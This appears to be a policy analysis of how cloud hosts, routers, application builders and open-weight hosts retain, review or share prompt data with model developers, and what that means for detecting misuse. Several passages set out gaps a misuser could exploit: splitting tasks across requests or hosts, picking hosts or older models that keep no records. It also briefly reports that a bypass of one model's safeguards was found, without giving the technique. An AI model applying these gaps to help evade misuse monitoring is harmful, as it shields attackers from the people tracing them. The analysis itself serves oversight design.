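
Six of the 13 companies scored zero on usage data, which includes how much, where and for what purposes people use a model. None published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. The monitoring score is higher partly because companies earn points for publishing policies, such as a way to report security flaws or a promise not to sue good-faith researchers. A company could score well on monitoring without examining many usage records.

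Wan and colleagues give credit to a developer that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the company it depends on for it. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, scored 80% and 100% on usage data, yet both said they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. Because the score measures candour, a developer can get full marks while knowing little about use. Some indicators also cover only the sales channels "for which the developer has usage data", which implies that there are channels for which it has none.

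The index contains little information about hosts. It scores Amazon for its Nova model, not for hosting Claude, and Microsoft declined to take part. The companies chose their flagship models in May 2025, so the scores also predate the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used a language model to help classify 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found matches in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation,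 and the universities had 53. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

Keyword searches can count a paper on medical chatbots that uses no records of real use, and miss a study of real conversations that contains none of the search terms. Companies also do research that they don't publish. Still, the study shows that outsiders can learn little from the published literature about how deployed models behave.

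It shows less about what developers know. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can't have the complete visibility into deployed models that Strauss and colleagues say companies have. One of their own examples is Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users. It covered people who used the company's own app but left out business customers who reached Claude through its programming interface. Even the developer that did best of these four on usage data had published mostly about the users it could see most easily.

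### The case for a host that tells the developer nothing

Some customers will prefer that the developer not see their data. A law firm that sends client files to a model can't check whether the developer keeps a promise not to train on them, or what else it does with them. If the host never passes the files on, the firm doesn't need to trust the developer. A customer can also use one cloud to try models from ten developers without leaving copies of its prompts with ten companies, any of which might have data stolen.

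Developers can also have a commercial interest in the content. Cobbe and colleagues describe how AI providers can test and refine their systems on customers' data, which lowers the cost of building the next version. A developer that sells its own coding assistant could also learn a lot from the traffic of a competing assistant built on its model. A host that does not share this traffic with the developer protects the competitor from that use of its data.

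This argument is strong, but it depends on the host being neutral, and the largest hosts aren't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models. The FTC found evidence that a cloud company, the kind of company customers would be trusting, planned to train on a partner's outputs. Keeping usage information from the developer doesn't stop a host from doing this. A host with no models of its own would have a better claim to neutrality, but it would still earn money from every request, which would give it a reason to be lenient with large customers.

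A host that tells the developer nothing about how customers use the model also protects every customer equally, including one attacking a hospital that has no say in the contract. The arrangement would be safe only if the host alone monitored use as well as it and the developer could together, even though it lacks the developer's knowledge of what the model can do.

The argument is strong against giving the developer whole conversations, which contain most of what a customer would want to protect, but much weaker against giving it an alert with a coded account number, a type of harm and a severity. A series of alerts might reveal that a security company is testing a particular client's systems, but it would be of little use for training a model or copying a product. A host that still wanted to be the only one monitoring its traffic could let an outside auditor insert simulated attacks and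 publish the share the host detected.

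## What Amazon, Google and Microsoft let model developers see

A few pages of documentation and contract terms determine what a developer learns from a cloud company, and the company can rewrite them. Amazon did so repeatedly in the summer of 2026. At the start of June, it told customers that Bedrock didn't store their prompts. About a week later, it told customers who wanted Anthropic's newest model that Anthropic would receive their prompts. By September, Amazon was storing and reviewing those prompts itself and sending none to Anthropic.

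### Accounts that developers cannot enter

AWS runs each developer's models in its own closed accounts, called model deployment accounts. The team that runs Bedrock owns and operates these accounts, with one for each developer in each Region (AWS's term for a separate group of data centres, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm).

Keeping developers out of Amazon's systems protects customers better than a promise not to look, because an Anthropic employee would have to break in to read a Bedrock customer's prompts. But Amazon can still send information to the developer, and whether it does so depends on its policies and contracts.

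Before Anthropic's newest models arrived in June 2026, Amazon's policy was not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* said that Bedrock neither stored nor shared them, and that no human had access to them. However, according to the early June edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS might "compile and share" metrics from its classifiers with the developer. The classifiers assigned each input or output a type of harm and a level of confidence, and AWS used the resulting metrics to look for repeated violations.

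AWS did not publish a list of what these metrics contained, and their usefulness depends on the details. Suppose Anthropic learned only that classifiers on Bedrock had flagged 400 requests for cyber misuse in a month. It could not tell whether the requests came from 400 customers or one unless each flag came with a coded account number. Neither company could check afterwards whether the flags were right, because AWS had kept no content. AWS also said only that it "may" share metrics, so a developer could not count on getting any.

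If the classifiers found a likely violation, AWS emailed the customer to ask about it and could suspend a customer who didn't reply or wouldn't comply. The documentation mentioned no role for the developer at that stage.

### Fable 5 and the requirement to share content

AWS began changing its service terms shortly before Anthropic released its new model. From 1 June, the terms stated that Bedrock might store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that compares successive versions of companies' terms, found no 30-day period in the version dated 29 May.

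Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with its 30-day retention rule for Covered Models. In its launch post, AWS told customers they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only after turning on `provider_data_share`, a setting that let AWS retain their prompts and outputs and share them with the developer. After that, AWS warned, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." AWS changed its service terms the same day. ConductAtlas recorded a new clause in which customers of certain Anthropic models agreed to let AWS transfer their content and related metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection.

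The June edition of AWS's retention rules allowed Fable 5 to run only under the `provider_data_share` setting. The same applied to Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered to a small group of vetted customers. Older Claude models did not require sharing, which left a gap in the planned monitoring. When a classifier declined a Fable 5 request, the customer could have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead, and AWS then applied Opus 4.8's rules to the answer. Anthropic would presumably have received the suspicious prompt but not Opus 4.8's answer.

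Customers objected quickly. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that regulated and European companies had chosen Bedrock because it separated them from the developers. Without that separation, Farris wrote, "AWS Bedrock is first-party Anthropic, with fewer features." Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's data, so lawyers would have to revise contracts, supplier lists and records of data processing before anyone could use the model.

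Farris also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. AWS released it together with the model, so security teams had no time to prepare. One command could change the setting for a whole account, and anyone with a suitable key could send it. One of the two ways to send the command went through a newer part of Bedrock that logs events under a different name, so a customer's monitoring tools might not detect the change. AWS offered a policy that let an organisation forbid every setting except zero retention, but according to Farris it published the instructions only after the launch announcement.

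InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected other reactions. One German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Another user's organisation handled health data and had the contract with AWS that US law requires for such data. That user asked whether Anthropic would offer one too.

The complaint about timing is hard to rebut, because AWS could have published the setting and the policy for blocking it weeks before releasing the model. Farris's claim that customers no longer had Bedrock's protection by default is less convincing, because a customer who did nothing still shared nothing, as Fable 5 would not run. But customers did lose the assurance that nobody in their organisation could turn sharing on, unless they found and applied the blocking policy.

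### The withdrawal of 12 June and the return

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control rules. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Tom's Hardware reported that the order also applied to Anthropic staff who were not US citizens.

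Amazon's researchers had found a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that calls to senior officials from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the shutdown. Amazon replied that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those conversations.

The episode shows that a host can take what it knows about a developer's model to the government. A developer that asks its hosts to look harder for problems therefore can't assume that the hosts will report what they find only to the developer. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon found the technique in customers' traffic, so the episode is not evidence about usage records themselves.

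Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (Classmethod, 2026) describes how, that same day, a tester at Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer from the model on Bedrock through Northern Virginia. A request sent from Tokyo failed with the message that data retention mode "default" was not available for this model. The tester did not establish why, but AWS applies retention settings to one Region at a time, so the most likely explanation is that the tester had opted in for Virginia and not for Tokyo.

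### Whether Anthropic ever received content from Bedrock

Amazon ended the sharing requirement on 1 September, or at most a few days earlier. Its terms of 20 August still contained the clause on transferring content to Anthropic, and ConductAtlas found that the terms dated 1 September did not. Also on 1 September, AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1 and told customers to use a new setting, `aws_review`, under which Amazon staff review content and the developer receives none. AWS had offered Fable 5 on Bedrock under the sharing requirement for about nine weeks, excluding the weeks when the model was unavailable.

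It is unclear whether any content reached Anthropic in those nine weeks. AWS's launch post, service terms and retention rules all described sharing, and the retention rules used the present tense: prompts and outputs "are shared with Anthropic". If these documents were accurate, AWS shared content with Anthropic during that period.

However, Securosis noticed in June that Anthropic was telling customers that content retained through Bedrock stayed in their AWS environment. AWS also contradicted itself in a shorter notice about the launch, which described Bedrock as keeping customers' data within AWS. AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a legacy setting and writes that review by developers "is not supported today", so the setting gives a permission that nobody uses. That wording doesn't establish whether such review was supported in July.

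Farris suggested that the two companies' statements could both be true if the content stayed on Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. Anthropic would not have held a copy, but it could have monitored the content just as well, and many customers would have been equally troubled.

Neither company appears to have stated publicly which of these happened. AWS may well have collected permission to share content before it had built a way to do so, then dropped the idea before building one. But this is a guess, and a company that ran confidential documents through Fable 5 in July would have to ask AWS to find out. AWS promises on a product page that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", but this is weak evidence because the page is undated and the service terms allowed such sharing for most of the summer.

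Neither company has explained the change. Customers had complained publicly since June, and the new arrangement addresses their main complaint. It also means Anthropic gave up, or never obtained, the ability to see directly how people use its most capable models on Bedrock.

### The four settings, and a request that AWS refuses

Bedrock now has four retention settings, which AWS calls modes and ranks from the least permissive to the most:

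| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no content |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's usual rule, which may include keeping content for safety purposes |
| `aws_review` | AWS may keep content and have its own staff review it |
| `provider_data_share` | Formerly, sharing with the developer; now the same handling as `aws_review` |

A customer can choose a mode for a whole account in one Region, or for a single project within the account. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that the project or account has no preference of its own. To find the mode that applies to a request, AWS looks first at the project, then at the account, and finally at the model's own default, and takes the first value that isn't `inherit`. Each model has a minimum mode. If the modes are numbered from 0 for `none` to 3 for `provider_data_share`, AWS runs the request only when

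$$\text{mode that applies} \geq \text{model's minimum}.$$

The software firm that built the claims assistant might set its account in Northern Virginia to `none` because its insurance customers insist on zero retention. If it then creates a project for a new version of the assistant and leaves the project at `inherit`, a programmer who tries Claude Fable 5.2 there will be blocked. AWS checks the project first, finds `inherit`, and so applies the account's setting of `none`, which is mode 0. Fable 5.2 requires `aws_review`, which is mode 2, so AWS lists the model as unavailable and blocks the request.

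The programmer can fix this by setting the project to `aws_review`. The project's own value now takes priority over the account's, the request runs, and AWS keeps the prompt and the answer for up to 30 days. The firm's other projects stay at `none`. (If the account had been at `aws_review` and the project at `none`, AWS would still have refused, because it uses the project's value even when that is the stricter one.)

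If the same project sends requests to Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps none of that content, because Opus 4.8 permits `none` and a more permissive setting does not change how AWS treats it. The model's rule determines what AWS does, within the limit set by the customer's mode. The `aws_review` setting therefore affects only the models that require it, though the insurers might reasonably worry on seeing it in the firm's settings.

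Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests, and only the newer one supports projects. A firm that uses the older one has to change the setting for its whole account in that Region. A customer's security team can also restrict the choice for the entire organisation, and AWS now offers an example policy for companies that will let AWS store their data but not let its staff review it. Employees of those companies can't use Fable 5.2 on Bedrock.

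The refusal is useful to Anthropic because customers can't opt out of retention without permission and keep using the model. Amazon's records therefore cover all of its Fable customers except those with special permission. AWS grants that permission for one account and one model at a time, "in coordination with the model provider", so Anthropic presumably learns which Bedrock customers have asked for zero retention, though it can't see what any Bedrock customer does with the model.

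### What Amazon reviews, and what it may pass on

According to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on the stored content, and may have staff review anything a classifier flags. AWS's retention rules, however, allow it to review content from any Fable request, so a cautious customer should probably assume that it can. AWS can also pass requests between Regions and stores content where it processes it, so the content may be stored in a different Region from the one where the customer sent the request.

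Some people are subject to these rules without having chosen a Bedrock setting. Under the September terms, users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, may have their inputs and outputs retained and reviewed if they select certain models. Many other Amazon services run on Bedrock, including those for call centres and medical notes, and AWS's terms allow its abuse detection to cover them too. In those cases Amazon is both the host and the application builder, and Anthropic is even further from the end user.

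AWS doesn't say in its documentation who built the classifiers that check Fable traffic. If Amazon built them, they may miss requests that Anthropic would recognise as serious. Either way, Anthropic can require Amazon to review content but can't directly see how well Amazon does it.

Under AWS's terms of 15 June, which ConductAtlas also recorded, AWS can still give a model's developer information about a customer's use of the model, as long as this doesn't include the customer's content. AWS added a clause about products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may put metadata into their requests. AWS may tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present so that Anthropic can work out how much each product is used. Anthropic could then learn that a request came from Claude Code without learning what the programmer wanted.

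That clause serves business purposes more than safety. The general permission is broader and could cover anything from a monthly total to an alert about one account. The 1 September revision removed the permission to transfer content but left in place any permission to share other information. However, AWS's page on abuse detection no longer includes the sentence about sharing classifier metrics. AWS may have stopped sharing them, or decided that the general permission already covered them. Either way, its public terms do not require it to send a developer anything about safety.

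Suppose an Amazon reviewer finds that an account has used Fable 5.2 to break into a retailer's systems. AWS can demand an explanation from the customer and suspend the account, and it may also tell Anthropic that a serious violation took place. Now suppose Anthropic had banned the same people from its own platform a week earlier. Anthropic has a full record of their earlier work, perhaps including their list of targets. Amazon doesn't know about that list, and Anthropic doesn't have the Bedrock transcript to compare with its own record. Unless one company gives the other enough detail to connect the two cases, each will treat its own as separate, and the attackers may well move to a third host.

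The two companies may have a private agreement that requires Amazon to report such cases. Anthropic will also be able to learn of cases involving some business customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring system it began to introduce in November. Metz reports that Anthropic receives an alert under this system, without the underlying content.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

For OpenAI's models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. Amazon doesn't mention human review for these models. It exempts four open-weight models from this retention, and eligible customers of the others can ask for zero retention. As with Claude, Amazon shares none of the stored content with the developer.

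Storing only flagged traffic exposes much less of an honest customer's business. As a hypothetical example, if an account sends 1,000 requests a day and the classifier flags 0.5% of them, AWS has 150 requests in storage after 30 days instead of 30,000. Most of the customer's contracts and source code would not be in storage, so a thief who broke in would get little of it.

The rule for OpenAI's models would also leave an investigator with little evidence when someone splits a harmful task into many requests. Suppose someone builds an attack tool through 40 harmless-looking requests and the classifier flags three of them. AWS would have only those three under the rule for OpenAI's models, but under the rule for Fable it would have all 40, along with the account's activity in the weeks before.

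OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can both help someone attack a computer network, so the difference probably depends more on what each developer asked for than on how dangerous its models are. AWS says the developer requires human review of Fable traffic. The developer evidently has some influence over what the host records, even though it can't read those records on Bedrock.

### Claude Platform on AWS

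Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the content and AWS's rules for Bedrock don't apply. According to Anthropic, retention there works as it does for customers who buy directly from the company. The customer turns it on for each workspace, a subdivision of its account, and Anthropic holds the retained content.

This lets Anthropic do what it can't on Bedrock. It can run its own classifiers over 30 days of content, compare an account's requests with one another and with those of Anthropic's direct customers, and have its approved reviewers read what the classifiers flag. It can also keep flagged content for longer, so an investigation can continue past the 30 days.

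Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock can look almost the same to a customer, since both offer Fable 5.1 through AWS. But Anthropic can examine the record of a suspicious project on Claude Platform on AWS, while only Amazon can examine the record of the same project on Bedrock. Someone who wants to avoid Anthropic's scrutiny can choose Bedrock, though they would still face Amazon's reviewers. Someone who uses both would split the evidence between the two companies.

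Honest customers choose between Amazon Bedrock and buying directly from Anthropic based on which company they already trust. A hospital that has a health data contract with Amazon but not with Anthropic has a good reason to prefer Bedrock. A start-up that already buys directly from Anthropic may see no difference between the two except in billing.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google's rule for Claude resembles Amazon's. Customers of Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on retention before they can use Covered Models, and the retained content stays in Google Cloud. The same applies to people who use the models through Claude Code with a Google Cloud login, because Claude Code then follows the cloud account's retention setting. Two programmers at the same company could therefore both use Claude Code while Google holds one's records and Anthropic holds the other's.

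Anthropic doesn't say whether flagged content on Google Cloud is reviewed by Google's staff or its own. If only Google's staff review it, Anthropic is in the same position as on Bedrock. If Anthropic's reviewers can read the content where it is stored, the arrangement is closer to the one Farris suspected Amazon of in June. The rule that content stays in Google Cloud presumably covers the version of Claude that Google manages but not the one that Anthropic manages.

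For Claude in Microsoft's Foundry service, the customer sets data retention for each Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to group and bill a customer's services. A customer with zero retention must create a separate subscription to use Covered Models. This is less flexible than Bedrock, where changing one project is enough, but a separate subscription makes it harder to accidentally send a confidential file to the wrong model.

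Anthropic tells Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud customers that their retained content stays with the cloud company, but it makes no such statement about Microsoft Foundry. Because Anthropic is the data processor for Claude on Foundry, it probably holds the content itself or controls access to it, even for the version of Claude that runs on Microsoft's servers. If so, Anthropic can see more of what customers do with Claude through Microsoft than through Amazon, even though Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

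Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure. Under the rules it published for the service in 2025, Microsoft could store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could review content when its systems detected possible abuse. OpenAI had no access to the prompts or outputs. Customers with sensitive data could apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which turned off the storage and the human review.

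Amazon's September arrangement for Fable therefore had a precedent. Microsoft was already storing content, reviewing it with its own staff and keeping it from the developer. The main difference is that Microsoft treated exemptions as a matter between itself and its customer, while on Bedrock Anthropic helps decide who may use Fable without retention.

The table gives the rules as of late 2026, except for the last row, which uses Microsoft's 2025 rules.

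| Service | Who stores content | Who reviews it | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems, then AWS staff | No content; AWS may share other information about use |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody, in ordinary cases | Automated screening only | No content; AWS may share other information about use |
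| OpenAI models on Bedrock, except four open-weight ones | AWS, flagged traffic only, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No content; AWS may share other information about use |
| Covered Models on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems, then its approved reviewers | The content, under access controls |
| Covered Models on Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud, for 30 days | Not specified by Anthropic | No copy outside Google Cloud |
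| Covered Models in Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, for 30 days | Probably Anthropic | Probably the content, under access controls |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, for up to 30 days | Microsoft's automated systems, then Microsoft staff | No content |

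## Application builders, routers and hosts of open-weight models

Amazon's and Google's rules apply to the holder of the cloud account, who often isn't the person typing the prompts. A firm that sells a writing assistant to 10,000 people may send all their requests through one account. When OpenAI or Anthropic hosts the model, it receives the content and can run classifiers on it, but it can't tell whether 40 questions about breaking into network appliances came from one person or 40. A cloud company has the same problem when it hosts the model, and the model's developer then usually receives no content.

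A shared account also limits what the host can do about misuse. The host can cut off the whole firm, including the 9,999 users who did nothing wrong, or ask the firm to identify the person responsible. The firm can do that only if it kept records linking each prompt to a user.

### A conversation that only the application builder keeps

Monte Carlo, which sells software that monitors other companies' data for faults, offers a Slack app that runs on Claude through Bedrock. In a data disclosure on Slack's website, Monte Carlo states that Bedrock processes each request in memory and discards it within seconds, and that Monte Carlo keeps the context of the conversation for up to 30 days.

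Suppose that on 1 March an intruder takes over an analyst's Slack account at one of Monte Carlo's customers and asks the app which tables feed the payroll system. An analyst might ask the same thing, so a classifier would have little reason to flag it. The customer discovers the break-in on 20 March. Monte Carlo can still retrieve the conversation and can probably tell which customer it belongs to. Amazon may have metadata showing that Monte Carlo's account called Claude at that hour, but this wouldn't show which of Monte Carlo's many customers the call was for. Anthropic has no content to search. By 5 April Monte Carlo would have deleted the conversation, and investigators could read it only if a copy survived in Slack.

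Monte Carlo doesn't name the Claude model it uses. If it switched to a Fable model without an exemption, its statement that Bedrock keeps nothing would become false, because AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who rely on such disclosures therefore depend on the builder to keep them current.

An application builder can also use models from several developers. Amplitude, which sells software for analysing how people use websites and apps, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and keeps the persistent logs in its own systems. If someone misused several of Amplitude's features, each developer's model might have handled only part of the activity, and only Amplitude could connect the parts.

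In other cases the developer sees the content, but neither the developer nor the reseller keeps it. The cloud company DigitalOcean doesn't store what its customers send to other companies' models. For Claude, it says that Anthropic may run classifiers on prompts and outputs, and that Anthropic deletes them after generating the answer, except where the law requires otherwise or to address malicious use. Anthropic can catch a blatant request with the classifiers, but once the text is deleted, the only full record is whatever DigitalOcean's customer kept.

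### Identifiers and customer checks

A builder that sends all its users' requests through one account can help OpenAI tell those users apart by attaching a pseudonymous user identifier to each request, as OpenAI recommends. OpenAI can then slow down its answers to one user while it runs extra checks, or block that user's identifier if it is confident of a violation. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier, even one it blocked by mistake.

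Identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity can lead the company to suspend an entire organisation's access to its more capable models if the organisation hasn't supplied them. If it has, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives a builder with thousands of paying users a good commercial reason to add the one line of code required. Anthropic also makes identifiers optional, and its *API Safeguards Tools* says they let the company pinpoint violations more precisely.

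According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the company's router forwards the identifier unchanged to whichever host serves the request, even if a second host takes over after the first fails. Two hosts could in principle compare identifiers and find that they had served the same person. For Claude on Bedrock, though, the identifier goes to Amazon's servers, and Anthropic would see it only if Amazon passed it on.

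These identifiers have several weaknesses, most of which come from letting the builder choose them:

- Someone who uses two applications will usually appear as two people. OpenRouter also folds the builder's identifier into a hashed identity of its own, so a builder that sends some requests directly and others through OpenRouter probably shows the developer two different strings for one user.
- For visitors who haven't signed in, OpenAI and Vercel suggest sending a session number, which makes a returning visitor look new.
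- A dishonest reseller can invent a fresh identifier for every request. Each apparent user would then have sent one harmless-looking prompt.
- Hashing an email address hides it only from people who don't already have it. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, if they know which hashing method the builder used. That could help a developer link a suspect to an account on its own platform, and it is also why a builder that cares about privacy might prefer random strings.

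The usefulness of an identifier also depends on how well the application checks its users. If it accepts any email address, a blocked user can return within minutes under a new identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Anthropic suggests requiring an account, linking an ID to each call, and warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break Anthropic's rules. It also suggests that builders on Bedrock store prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts. These pages mostly offer advice, and a builder's obligations depend on its contract.

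### Coding tools and the Fable models

GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, lets programmers choose among models from different developers. GitHub lists Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts of the Claude models and has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic for Copilot's generally available features. So when a programmer uses an ordinary Claude model, Anthropic either never receives the request or, with few exceptions, discards it after answering.

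By contrast, when Fable 5 came out in June, GitHub (2026) told customers that Anthropic would retain prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers. Anthropic's own rule is at least 30 days, with longer storage for safety investigations. GitHub left the model off for business and enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. It did the same for Fable 5.1 in September, when GitHub (2026) added that enabling the model counts as acknowledging the retention requirement.

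Anthropic's exemption from data retention for eligible enterprises on Copilot runs until the end of 2026, after which they will need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. GitHub also sells Fable 5.1 to individual subscribers but offers the exemption only to enterprises, so for the rest of the year Anthropic may be able to examine code from individual subscribers but not from exempt enterprises.

Under the standard rule, Anthropic gets more usage data from Copilot than from Bedrock, where Amazon does not share the content with it. The Copilot data is more useful if Anthropic can tell one programmer from another. GitHub did not say, when it announced both models, whether it sends Anthropic an identifier for each user. If it doesn't, Anthropic could see an alarming request and still have trouble finding the same person's other sessions.

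Zed, a code editor with built-in AI features, reverses the Monte Carlo arrangement. According to Zed's *AI Privacy*, the company keeps no prompts by default and can't opt out of Anthropic's retention for Covered Models. When a programmer uses Fable through Zed, the provider therefore stores a copy and Zed, by default, does not. If the same programmer selects an older Claude model, Zed's agreements require the provider to discard the content too, so anyone can avoid leaving a record by choosing a weaker model. This makes sense if the most serious misuse needs the strongest model, but it would miss someone who uses Fable for the hard part of a project and an older model for the rest.

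Anthropic's *Covered Models* also limits the temporary exemption from retention to eligible customers' "own internal business applications". It is sensible to keep content from products open to the public, because their makers may know only users' email addresses, whereas an employer knows its staff. But Anthropic also lets the makers of certain products built on Claude extend the exemption to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Copilot customers ask their GitHub account team whether they qualify. GitHub doesn't say which company decides, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic learns who the exempt customers are.

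### What OpenRouter logs, passes on and publishes

OpenRouter stores metadata on every request, such as token counts and how long the answer took, and doesn't let customers delete these logs. It stores prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, with two exceptions. It now screens all traffic for child sexual abuse material and may keep any suspected material, and it may keep content from requests to some hosts to prevent abuse. Customers who let OpenRouter use their content to improve its product get a 1% discount.

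The router must pass the content to a host, whose own rules apply. OpenRouter sorts hosts' policies into three tiers. Zero-retention hosts don't routinely store anything. When a request goes to a "Safety Retention" host, the host or OpenRouter may keep the prompt and response, but only to prevent abuse. The rest keep data for a stated period and may train on it if OpenRouter marks them as doing so. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required Safety Retention for its own models on Vertex, its AI cloud service, and may keep prompts that its classifiers flag for up to 90 days.

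A customer who asks for zero retention can also choose whether to allow Safety Retention hosts. By default, OpenRouter allows them for self-service accounts and excludes them for enterprise accounts. This makes sense for monitoring because OpenRouter probably knows less about someone who signed up with a card than about a company with a negotiated contract. But self-service customers can choose to exclude these hosts, and anyone planning something harmful has a reason to do so.

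OpenRouter also publishes some of its usage data, including rankings of models by tokens used. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter's public data to work out which applications were using which models. In one week in April 2025, Chub AI, an app for role-playing with invented characters, used about 17 billion tokens across the models where it ranked among the top 20 public applications. A developer can use these figures to see which products send its model the most traffic through OpenRouter. However, applications can decline to be listed, as one built for misuse presumably would.

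In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's metadata on billions of requests without seeing the text. To learn what people used models for, they relied on OpenRouter's labels for about 0.25% of prompts. OpenRouter produced these with a Google classifier, which read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned topics such as programming or role-play. The researchers located users by billing address, so if a company in Singapore resold access to people in ten countries, those people's use would be counted under Singapore.

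This data is good for market research but poor for safety monitoring. Requests for malware and for an invoice template could both count as programming. Sampling also breaks up the sequences of requests that investigators need. If someone divides a harmful project into 40 requests, a 0.25% sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them ($1 - 0.9975^{40}$) and about a 0.5% chance of including two or more. Even then, OpenRouter couldn't link those requests to each other, at least for customers who haven't opted in, because it stores their labels without an account or user ID.

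Aubakirova and colleagues also found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. DeepSeek's models led with 14.4 trillion tokens in about a year. When another company hosted the model, DeepSeek could probably learn more about that traffic from OpenRouter's published charts than from the host.

### Open-weight models after the download

A downloaded model is a very large file of numbers. Software on the user's machine can use those numbers to answer prompts without connecting to the developer. A developer could add a reporting feature to the software it supplies with the model, but users can remove it or run the model with other software.

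Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor deployments, notice patterns of abuse, trace an incident to its source or recall the model. It can publish a safer version, but users have to choose to install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has accepted these limits itself.

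The developer can still watch how people use the model before it releases the weights. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider access through an API followed, and the weights came last. A developer that runs the API during such a period can keep usage records and fix the problems it finds. But it will learn mostly about people who don't mind being watched, because others can wait if they expect the weights to be public in a few weeks.

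The largest open-weight models need a lot of expensive hardware, so many customers rent access from a host instead of downloading the model. The host receives every prompt and could keep records, though several hosts advertise that they don't. Together AI's *Zero data retention* says the company turns storage off by default for new organisations. If a customer turns it on, Together may use the content to improve its products but doesn't share it with third parties, according to Together AI's *Privacy and security*. Cloudflare's *Data usage* says the company may store customers' prompts and outputs if they use one of its storage services together with the model, and won't use the content to train models or improve services without their consent.

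Copilot also includes an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It runs on Azure servers managed by GitHub and Microsoft. GitHub promises that customers' prompts and responses don't go to Moonshot, which will reassure companies that don't want their source code to end up in China. GitHub also warns that Kimi may be less aligned than Copilot's other models and more likely to produce harmful content. GitHub runs its own content filters on Kimi's traffic, but Moonshot has no obvious way to find out what they catch.

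Some hosts of open-weight models don't promise zero data retention. OpenRouter lists some open-weight models on Vertex under Safety Retention, so Google may be keeping records of their misuse. No developer made Google do this, whereas Anthropic could require Amazon to retain and review content from Fable on Bedrock because Amazon needed Anthropic's agreement to sell the model. A host that has downloaded open weights under a permissive licence needs no further agreement from the developer. Cloudflare tells customers that a model's licence is between them and the model provider, so the developer has a legal tie to users it can't see.

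### Indirect signals

Tse and colleagues suggest several substitutes for direct monitoring, starting with evidence of how comparable closed models are abused. If criminals start using a closed model to write a new kind of scam message, some are probably using open-weight models for it too. The developer of an open-weight model can then test whether its model helps with the scam and train the next version to refuse. This works for popular, opportunistic misuse, but less well for people who chose an open-weight model because closed models refused their requests or closed developers banned them, since their methods may differ from anything those developers see. Closed developers also publish only some of what they find.

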